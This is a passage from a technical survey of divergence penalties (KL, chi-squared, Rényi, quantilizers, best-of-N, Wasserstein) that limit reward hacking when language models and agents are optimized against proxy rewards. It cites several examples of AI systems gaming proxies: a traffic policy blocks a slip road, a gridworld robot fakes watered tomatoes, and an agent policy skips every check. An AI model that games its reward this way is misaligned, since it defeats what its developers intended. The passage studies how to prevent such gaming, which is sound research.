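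The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. These are the average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

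At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The large gaps occur at settings that a competent DPO user would avoid, and the same β again gives χPO a stronger penalty. But a developer without a reliable judge may not find out that a setting is bad, and χPO degrades far less than DPO at such settings. χPO still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

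The theory's guarantee weakens quickly as the range of rewards grows, because it contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards span five points. The ideal β depends on quantities that no one can measure in advance. The guarantee also assumes that each response has a single score that explains people's choices. If preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the team prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind.

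### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The inequality also applies outside language models, to an agent that acts over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers proxies that designers choose because they track what the designers want under ordinary behaviour. In simulated motorway traffic with a few automated cars, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as every car drives roughly as a person would. A policy trained on average speed alone parks a car on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it. The blocked drivers never arrive, but traffic on the motorway flows freely and average speed rises.

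They define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward, measured over the states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. Theorem 5.1 then gives a floor, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference:

> true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

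The proof applies the variance inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which is the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. This part has variance 1 − r².

The guarantee covers a narrow range. If r = 0.5 and the policy raises the proxy by three standard deviations, chi-squared must be at least 9 by the variance inequality, but the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward only if chi-squared is below 12. A policy therefore has to achieve its proxy gain with close to the smallest possible chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which the lower bound on improvement is never positive, even though a better policy than the reference exists. Maximizing the lower bound can still prevent reward hacking in theory, because staying at the reference always gives a bound of zero.

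Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the result by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

> worst-case true gain = r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

In the example with a chi-squared of 10, the sharper formula raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.52 to 0.63 standard deviations. But both formulas reach zero at a chi-squared of 12, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies.

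### Where the agent goes as well as what it does

The chi-squared divergence in Theorem 5.1 compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there over a whole run. The usual penalty compares only the two policies' action choices in the states the trained policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference each time takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

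Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action choices gives no general guarantee, whichever f-divergence it uses. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a good state for a permanently bad one, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL between their action choices is 0.004 nats per step. Over runs of about a hundred steps, the good state accounts for a third of the time spent in the two states, down from a half under the reference. If the runs are made longer and the leaving probabilities proportionally smaller, the per-step penalty shrinks towards zero, but the change in how the agent's time is divided stays the same size.

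Occupancy is harder to measure because no formula gives it. The ORPO algorithm trains a second network, called a discriminator, to identify which of the two policies produced a given state and action. A perfect discriminator's output equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. ORPO uses this output to compute a penalty, which it subtracts from the reward.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. If each token counts as an action instead, the KL versions are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two penalties differ for an agent that calls tools or talks with a user, because it meets outcomes it doesn't control and can reach the same situation by several routes.

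### Five environments

The five experiments cover traffic, insulin dosing, a pandemic simulation whose proxy reward omits the political damage from lockdowns, a toy gridworld where a robot can make all the tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler, and RLHF. The RLHF experiment uses a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table shows median true rewards over five runs at the best penalty weight, and higher is better. The occupancy rows show the better of two versions, one using states and the other using state-action pairs.

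| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.07 | same as actions |
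| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Having some penalty matters most, and switching it from actions to occupancy usually helps more than switching from KL to chi-squared. On the glucose task, switching the KL penalty from actions to occupancy improves the result by 24.5 thousand, and then switching to chi-squared adds 1.3 thousand. In the pandemic simulation, KL on occupancy has a higher median than chi-squared on occupancy, though the difference is within KL's spread across runs. With penalties on actions, chi-squared is slightly ahead of KL in traffic and slightly behind in the other three simulations. Chi-squared gives a large gain over KL only in the gridworld, and only when the penalty is on occupancy.

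In RLHF, the median score with chi-squared is 0.13 points higher than with KL, and the standard deviations across runs are 0.07 and 0.27 respectively. Removing the penalty lowers the score by more than seven points. Reliability is a better argument for chi-squared than the median. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the five chi-squared runs beat the reference between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because of reward hacking in one run. Chi-squared also beat the reference at five of the nine penalty weights tested, which span a factor of a hundred, while KL did so at two. The researchers picked the best weight using the true reward, which a real developer can't see, so working at more weights matters more than the 0.13-point difference.

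Even that evidence is limited, because the RLHF experiment compared chi-squared with an unusually weak form of KL. Its KL runs used k3 as a loss, which caps the weight against any new response at 1. The chi-squared loss has no cap, and its weight is about 10,000 for a response that the policy gives 1% of the time and the reference gives once in a million. Putting k1 in the reward might have closed some of the gap.

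An advantage this small may not change what developers do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that RLHF researchers have used many other regularisers and then dropped them from the next model in the same line of work.

### When the penalty is too strict

A cap on the probability ratio also limits what the policy can learn. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy's ratio never exceeds 21, so its KL from the reference never exceeds log 21, or 3.0 nats for a whole response. That might be enough for short summaries, but slight changes of phrasing over a long response can add up to 20 nats. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, which at 20 nats is 485 million, far larger than everything else in the penalty. To allow such changes, β would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cap on the ratio would then be as loose as KL's at β = 0.05 and would no longer stop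 one-in-a-million behaviour. Applying the chi-squared penalty to each token separately would avoid this build-up, but the guarantees for whole responses would no longer apply.

For the same reason, chi-squared suits a reference that is already capable. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that solves it reliably needs a ratio of a million, and from the outside it looks just like a policy that has found a one-in-a-million exploit. No algorithm can escape this with the same information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model, there is a case where it falls short of the target policy by at least

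> ¼ · √( coverage of the target policy × mean squared error of the reward model )

For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, a root-mean-square error of only 0.001 can cost 0.25 points.

The same paper applies the chi-squared penalty when the model generates answers rather than during training. The method samples many responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that increases linearly with its score above a cutoff. On grade-school mathematics with a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the chi-squared method levelled off. The chi-squared method avoids the decline by not using extra samples past a certain point.

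How much this caution helps depends on how the scores are distributed. *Best-of-Tails* argues that when high scores are very rare, a chi-squared rule wastes most of the search, and an exponential rule like KL's finds better answers. When many responses score near the maximum, the top scores are less trustworthy and caution helps. Its method estimates the shape of the scores' upper tail for each prompt and uses that estimate to move between the KL and chi-squared rules. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it improved on fixed rules across a range of models. But because the adjustment relies on sampled scores, it can't account for an exploit that doesn't appear in the samples.

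A chi-squared penalty also inherits the reference's mistakes. If the reference gives 1% probability to an action that trusted people almost never take, a policy that always takes it has a chi-squared divergence of only 99 from the reference.

### Ratios too large to estimate

Chi-squared gives heavy weight to large probability ratios, which makes it protective but also hard to estimate from samples. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, the true chi-squared is 100. Most batches of 32 responses miss the rare one and give an estimate of about −0.01. If the rare response appears once, the estimate is about 312.

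Laidlaw and colleagues clipped the penalty that ORPO subtracts from the reward, because such values caused numerical errors when they trained without a clip. Making the clip ten times looser or tighter changed the results little. But a clipped penalty stops growing once a response is rare enough, and the guarantee requires it to keep growing. They also dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. In the example, this would discard the rare response and give an estimate near zero. A low estimate makes ORPO's penalty stronger, because the algorithm divides by the estimate's square root, but it would be useless for monitoring safety.

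The discriminator can also fail without any clipping. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's policies still visited situations that the reference never reached, where the penalty should have been overwhelming. They traced this to a discriminator that received too few updates in each round of training and so underestimated the ratios. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case rewards. However, their bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

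Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty is infinite if the policy does anything that the reference never does, and Theorem 5.1 excludes such policies. Liu and colleagues explain that some exclusion is unavoidable, because a correlation measured over the reference's behaviour does not constrain the true reward elsewhere, so the worst case there is unbounded. When they compared policies by worst-case reward, they left out runs that entered states the reference never visits and reported separately how often the policy visited those states. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but caution that the discriminator may have failed to recognise them.

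## Rényi divergences and caps on the probability ratio

KL and chi-squared differ in how heavily they weight large probability ratios, and one formula with an adjustable exponent covers both. At an order α above zero and not equal to 1, the Rényi divergence is

> D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α)

The sum is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the probability ratio raised to the power α − 1. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out how the family fits together. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For any two policies, the divergence never falls as the order rises. In the example where training raises one response to 1%:

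| Order α | Reference 10⁻⁶, nats | Reference 10⁻¹², nats | Reference 0, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.082 | 0.220 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.85 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.8 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.6 | 18.4 | infinite |
| Infinite | 9.2 | 23.0 | infinite |

If the policy gives a response probability p = 1%, making that response ten times rarer under the reference adds 0.023 nats to the KL divergence. The same change eventually adds 2.3 nats to a Rényi divergence of any order α above 1. This starts when the reference probability falls to roughly p^m, where m = α/(α − 1). That threshold is 10⁻⁴ at order 2, 10⁻⁶ at order 1.5 and 10⁻²² at order 1.1. Orders below 1 don't guard against new behaviour, because the divergence stays finite and tiny even when the reference never produces it.

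### How the order limits reward errors

The same number m tells a developer which rewards an order can handle. Let R be a reward, or the error in one. The policy's average of |R| equals the reference's average of the ratio times |R|. Hölder's inequality then gives

> average of ratio · |R| ≤ (average of ratio^α)^(1/α) · (average of |R|^m)^(1/m)

with every average taken over the reference. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, the first factor on the right is e^(D_α/m), so

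> policy's average of |R| ≤ ( e^(D_α) · reference's average of |R|^m )^(1/m)

At order 2, m is 2 and the bound requires a finite average square, as the chi-squared guarantees did. At order 1.5, m is 3 and the bound requires a finite average cube. At infinite order, m is 1, so a finite average is enough. As the order falls to 1, m grows without limit, which fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that KL limits the reward only when the reward has a light tail.

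For a reward with P(U > t) = t⁻³, the average of U^m is finite only if m is below 3, which means the Rényi order must be above 1.5. This threshold is exact, because when the policy raises the probability of rewards above t to 10/t, the Rényi divergence goes to zero as t grows at any order below 1.5 and grows without limit at any order above it. For the t^(−1.5) tail, where the chi-squared penalty failed, the order must be above 3.

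A higher order also restricts useful learning more. Suppose a developer limits the divergence to 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, and uses the whole budget on one response:

| Order of the limit | Exploit, reference probability 10⁻⁶ | Correct answer, reference probability 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 32% |
| Infinite | 0.01% | 10% |

The developer could loosen the limits on the two higher-order divergences until the correct answer also reaches 75%. The exploit could then reach 2.4% at order 2 and 0.075% at infinite order, so both limits still separate the exploit from the correct answer far better than KL does.

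### A limit works better than a penalty

Subtracting β times a Rényi divergence from the reward is riskier than capping the divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës point out that if a policy restricts the reference to a set of responses and keeps their relative probabilities, its divergence at every order is equal to minus the logarithm of the set's reference probability. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million exploit is therefore 13.8 nats from the reference whether the order is 1, 2 or infinite. With β = 0.05 and a reward gap of one point, its penalized score is 0.31 higher than the reference's at any order, as it was under KL. Under an order-2 penalty, the best policy gives the exploit every time.

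Training might never get there, though. Raising the exploit's share to 10% gains 0.1 points but adds a penalty of 0.46. The policy scores worse than the reference until that share passes about 65%, so training in small steps would probably settle near the reference, with the exploit at about 11 in a million. One large update could still carry the policy across this low-scoring range. The range can exist because, as van Erven and Harremoës note, Rényi divergences above order 1 are not convex in the policy. Chi-squared is convex, so it has no second peak. A hard limit on the order-2 divergence is also safe, because it is equivalent to a limit on chi-squared.

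### Quantilizers

A hard limit on the Rényi divergence of infinite order means that no response may become more than C times as likely as it is under the reference. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy under such a cap. It ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each response it keeps becomes 1/f times as likely, and all others get probability zero (apart from ties at the cutoff).

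The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(y) be the harm from response y, which the designers may know nothing about, except that it is never negative. Then

> Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ ( π_ref(y)/f ) · c(y) = (1/f) · reference's expected harm

If the reference causes a disaster once in a million responses, a quantilizer with f = 1% causes one at most once in ten thousand.

No other policy achieves a higher proxy reward with the same guarantee. If a policy made some response more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference policy, a harm concentrated on that response would break the bound. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore obey the cap, and a policy maximizes proxy reward under the cap by giving the highest-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows, starting from the top.

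Harm that is never negative is a stronger assumption than it may look. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unseen remainder. Suppose the remainder averages at least −k under the reference and never exceeds c. The quantilizer's guarantee is then

> true reward ≥ proxy reward − k/f − c · (1 − f)/f

where both rewards are averages under the quantilizer. With f = 1%, k = 0.01 and c = 0, the unseen loss is at most 1 point. Allowing unseen benefits of up to 0.1 points raises the possible loss to 10.9. The reason is that ordinary behaviour may do a lot of harm and a lot of good that roughly cancel, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful part and drop the rest. If the unseen benefits have no upper limit, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do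 poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks and games with flawed proxy rewards. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to travel forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. On all three tasks, they earned more true reward than an agent trained directly on the proxy, which in Hopper leaned over and fell.

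Imitation of all the demonstrations was a much harder baseline to beat. The 1% quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Too little data may have been part of the problem, since the top 1% of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations is only about 38, and Video Pinball had 380 demonstrations in total. A network fitted to so few examples also makes its own errors, and nothing then keeps the probability ratio under the cap.

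### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling caps the probability ratio to the reference policy at N. It can return a response only if at least one of N draws from the reference produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's reference probability. Expected harm is therefore at most N times its level under the reference policy. The same argument holds for any rule that picks one of N draws, including the softened best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

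The KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is tighter than the log N bound implied by its probability-ratio cap of N. Many papers used this expression as the exact value until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true KL is at most log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The formula is accurate for long responses because N draws almost never contain the same text twice.

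For long responses and N = 100, the Rényi divergence of best-of-N from the reference is 3.6 nats at order 1 (the KL), 3.9 at order 2 and 4.6 at infinite order. The order-1 and infinite-order values differ by less than one nat for any N. KL is therefore a good indication of how far best-of-N can go, whereas a policy from reinforcement learning can have a KL of 0.082 nats and still give some response 10,000 times its reference probability.

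A cap of N still allows overoptimization as N grows. Huang and colleagues, in their analysis of best-of-N, compare its true reward with that of any target policy. Let C be the target's coverage, R the range of rewards and ε the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference. Once N is large enough relative to C, and up to constant factors,

> shortfall ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

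The first term falls with N because more draws make a good response more likely to turn up. The second term grows with N because N caps the probability ratio: if no ratio exceeds N, coverage is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the reward error becomes √(N · ε²). Take R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, and ignore constants and logarithms. The two terms balance near N = 460, at about 0.02 each, while the best guarantee possible for any method is about 0.003. Huang's team construct cases where best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), so the second term is roughly tight.

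Their replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, is the chi-squared sampling method described earlier. A separate setting, β, controls the strength of the penalty, and the method chooses its cutoff λ so that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the N responses equals 1. For a fixed β, extra samples cannot push its true reward below a guaranteed level. It also needs few samples, because rejection sampling takes roughly as many draws as the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the reference policy's. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy needs on the order of 20 draws, while the KL policy needs up to 485 million.

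In the main experiments, Phi-3-Mini answered mathematics and science questions, with four reward models and a budget of 8,192 samples. InferenceTimePessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, but only one gap was clearly larger than the error bars. With the weakest reward model on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N lowered the reference policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the team chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

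Huang and colleagues attribute the small gaps to answers being either right or wrong. The ideal policy is then the reference restricted to correct answers. As with the quantilizer, its divergence is the same at every order, so its average ratio equals its largest ratio. In that case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further in defence of best-of-N. (Block is an author of both papers.) They measure success by how often a judge prefers the chosen response to one from the reference, and reward-model error by how often the model ranks a pair wrongly. On those measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own alternative. Best-of-N still overoptimizes when N is too large, so their alternative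 penalizes only the probability in excess of a cap M:

> Σ max( 0, π(y) − M · π_ref(y) )

This excess is at most 1, even for behaviour that the reference never shows, so a penalty on it is never infinite. But a penalty with a fixed weight would not stop a policy from exploiting a very large reward error. Win rates hide this problem because they count every win equally, whatever the margin.

### Caps that compound over long runs

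A cap on each token's probability ratio is much weaker than the same cap on the whole response. If the policy may make each token at most 1.1 times as likely as the reference does, the ratio for a 1,000-token response can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁹⁵. Suppose every token is a coin flip that the policy shifts from 50–50 to 55–45. Rényi divergences add up over independent steps, so over 1,000 tokens they total 5 nats at order 1, 10 nats at order 2 and 95 nats at infinite order.

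The e⁹⁵ figure overstates the danger in this example because most of it comes from one exact string that neither policy will ever produce. But the same cap can allow behaviour that matters. For example, if an agent's reference policy pauses to check its work with 9% probability at each of 145 points, it skips every check in about one run in a million. A policy that always skips them has a probability ratio of only about 1.1 at each point.

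The per-token cap stops abrupt changes. A token with a reference probability of one in a million can rise only to 1.1 in a million, whereas the average KL per token would barely increase if that token became certain. Holding a whole 1,000-token response to a ratio of 100 would require a cap of 1.0046 per token, which is too tight for the policy to learn much. A running budget on the product of the ratios would be more flexible because the policy could use it where it matters, as the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did with its KL budget.

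Quantilizers have the same weakness. An agent that samples from the top 10% of its actions at each of ten decisions can make a sequence of choices ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. Sampling from the top 10% of whole sequences instead limits the factor to ten, but then the agent has to generate and score complete plans before it acts.

### Few tests in policy training

Few experiments test Rényi penalties directly, and most experiments with related penalties use the wrong orders for this problem. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) and *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studied alpha-divergences, a family built from the same powers of the ratio, with KL at order 1 and chi-squared at order 2. The 2018 paper compared several orders on bandit problems and standard reinforcement learning tasks, but its constraint limits the size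 of each update rather than tying the policy to a fixed trusted reference. *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2019) cites earlier work that used a Rényi penalty to reduce the noise from reusing old data. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces that noise to the variance of the probability ratios, which equals chi-squared.

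For language models, *APO* (2025) varies the divergence between reverse and forward KL and leaves values outside that range to future work. According to *AlphaPO* (2025), an earlier extension of DPO tried the same range and found that no setting gave better alignment than reverse KL. *AlphaPO* reports gains from other values, but it also normalizes rewards by response length. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also covers the range, but replaces the reference with a filtered target distribution. In Rényi terms, all of these lie between orders 0 and 1, as does the α = 0.5 penalty in a broader comparison of divergences, so they penalize new behaviour less than KL does.

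*Entropy Regularization* (2026) tests penalties of order 0.5 and 2 on the model's own entropy. On grade-school mathematics, the model reached 57.2% accuracy with order 0.5 and 57.5% with order 2, both at the highest strength, compared with 47.2% without a penalty. Because these penalties act on the model's own entropy, they don't measure how far it has moved from a reference policy.

*Best-of-Tails* comes closest to testing orders between KL and chi-squared, though only for choosing among sampled responses. It uses the Tsallis divergence, which is a Rényi divergence without the logarithm. With a reward gap of one point, β = 0.05 and the penalty scaled to match KL for small changes, the best policy could make a sufficiently rare response about 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy at order 1 (KL), 121 times at order 1.5 and 21 times at order 2 (chi-squared). Order 1.5 therefore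 keeps most of chi-squared's protection while leaving the policy more room to learn. That makes it an obvious candidate for a training run, but nobody seems to have published one.

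## What GAN training showed about distributions that do not overlap

KL, chi-squared and the Rényi divergences all compare two distributions through probability ratios. If the distributions have no outcomes in common, every ratio is zero or infinite, so the divergence is the same whether they are close together or far apart. Researchers training image generators encountered this problem in 2017, and their best-known answer was the Wasserstein distance, which others have since tried as a penalty on policies.

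Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator looks at an image x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that its images get higher values of D. If p and g are the densities of real and generated images, the best possible discriminator is

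> D*(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + g(x) )

In the original formulation, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) over its own images. Against the best discriminator, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their even mixture m:

> JS(p, g) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(g ‖ m), where m = (p + g)/2

Since m is at least p/2 and at least g/2 everywhere, neither p/m nor g/m can exceed 2. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and it reaches that value when the two distributions do not overlap.

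### Why real and generated images barely overlap

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but a generator often produces one from about 100 random numbers. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that the outputs of such a generator lie on a collection of surfaces with at most 100 dimensions. These surfaces have zero volume in the 12,288-dimensional space of images. Real photographs also seem to lie on a thin set, since almost all images with randomly chosen pixels look like static.

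Thin sets that cross still share almost nothing. For example, two curves on paper typically cross at isolated points, and a point picked at random along either curve has zero probability of being a crossing. Arjovsky and Bottou prove the equivalent for surfaces in higher dimensions, except when two surfaces line up exactly, and an arbitrarily small random shift destroys that alignment with probability 1. For distributions on surfaces that do not line up, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and KL is infinite in both directions, however close together the surfaces lie, so a generator could produce excellent images and still have an infinite KL from the distribution of real ones.

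### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) reduces the problem to one parameter. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical segment of length 1. The generator produces an identical segment shifted sideways by a distance θ, and training has to bring θ to zero.

| Separation θ | KL, either direction | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
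| 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here it is 1, because all the real data and none of the generated data lie on the left-hand line. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the shortest way is to move every point sideways by θ, so the Wasserstein distance is θ.

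Whenever the two lines are separated, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, and so is the Rényi divergence of every order. Rényi divergences of order below 1 stayed finite when a policy added one new behaviour to those it shared with the reference, but they are infinite here because the two lines have no points in common.

Gradient descent can improve θ only if small changes in θ change the loss. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance stay constant until the lines coincide, then drop to zero, so their gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart.

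### Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

The same flatness appears in the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that when the two sets barely overlap, some smooth discriminator outputs 1 on essentially all real images and 0 on essentially all generated ones, and is constant in a small neighbourhood of almost every image. The generator learns from how D changes when an image changes slightly, so a discriminator that is constant around each image teaches it nothing. If the actual discriminator's output and slope are within ε of the perfect one's, then

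> size of the generator's gradient < M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. This puts the developer in an awkward position. The loss approximates the Jensen–Shannon divergence only if the discriminator is nearly optimal, and by then the gradient has nearly vanished.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error quickly approached zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked very good. In the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps of discriminator training.

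Most GANs actually use a different loss, in which the generator minimises −log D. With an optimal discriminator, and where both densities exist, Arjovsky and Bottou show that its gradient is that of

> KL(g ‖ p) − 2 · JS(g, p)

The KL term has the same mode-seeking direction as the RLHF penalty, which is consistent with GANs' tendency to produce good-looking but repetitive output. The Jensen–Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart.

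Arjovsky and Bottou also treat the discriminator's errors as random noise and derive that updates under this loss have infinite variance. They concede that it is too strong to assume the errors in the discriminator's output are independent of the errors in its slope. In their experiments, the gradients still grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the generator had already converged.

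The proposed remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images, which spreads the thin sets out until they overlap. In the parallel-lines example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the KL equal to θ²/(2σ²), which is finite and shrinks smoothly with θ. This is the same mean-gap term that caused problems for the robot policies, and it is just as steep here when σ is small, so the noise has to start wide and narrow gradually. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same idea to video generators, smoothing both distributions with noise because the gradient of the KL diverges at low-probability samples.

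### The Wasserstein GAN

Computing the Wasserstein distance directly would mean searching over every way of moving one distribution onto the other. Arjovsky and colleagues use an equivalent form, known as the dual:

> W(p, g) = max over f of [ average of f over real images − average of f over generated images ]

The maximum is over functions f that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning f changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. For the parallel lines, a function that falls by one unit for each unit moved to the right attains the maximum, θ. Its slope is the same everywhere, so it gives the generator a direction to move in from any distance. If f may have any slope but must stay between 0 and 1, the same formula gives total variation. Such a function can drop from 1 to 0 across any gap, however small, so total variation is the same for a narrow gap as for a wide one.

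In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a network called the critic serves as f and can output any number, not just a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues update the critic five times for each generator update. To limit the critic's slope, they clip each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update. This guarantees some maximum slope K, but K is unknown, so the critic can estimate the distance only up to that factor. They call clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the limit, because a wide clipping range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in a deep network.

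They compared WGAN with a standard GAN on photographs of bedrooms, using three generators:

- With a standard convolutional generator, both methods produced good images.
- With a simplified version that lacked batch normalisation (a technique for rescaling signals inside a network), the standard GAN failed and WGAN still worked.
- With a generator that had no convolutional layers, WGAN's images were worse than before but better than the standard GAN's, which showed considerable mode collapse, meaning that the generator repeats a few kinds of image.

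WGAN's loss also fell as its images improved, and it stayed flat in a run that failed. The standard GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near log 2 or rose while the images improved. A developer could therefore use WGAN's loss to monitor training, but not to compare models with different critics. The evidence came from one dataset, and the researchers judged the images by eye. WGAN training was sometimes unstable with high learning rates or with optimisers that use momentum.

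### Standard GANs that learn anyway

Within a year, *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) ran the parallel-lines example with a standard GAN, and the generated line moved onto the real one. This GAN used the −log D loss, and much of the vanishing-gradient critique applies only to log(1 − D). If the discriminator gives a generated image a one-in-a-million chance of being real, the gradient with respect to its raw score, before conversion to a probability, is about 10⁻⁶ for log(1 − D) and about 1 for −log D. The −log D loss therefore gives the generator a usable signal as long as the raw score still rises toward the real data.

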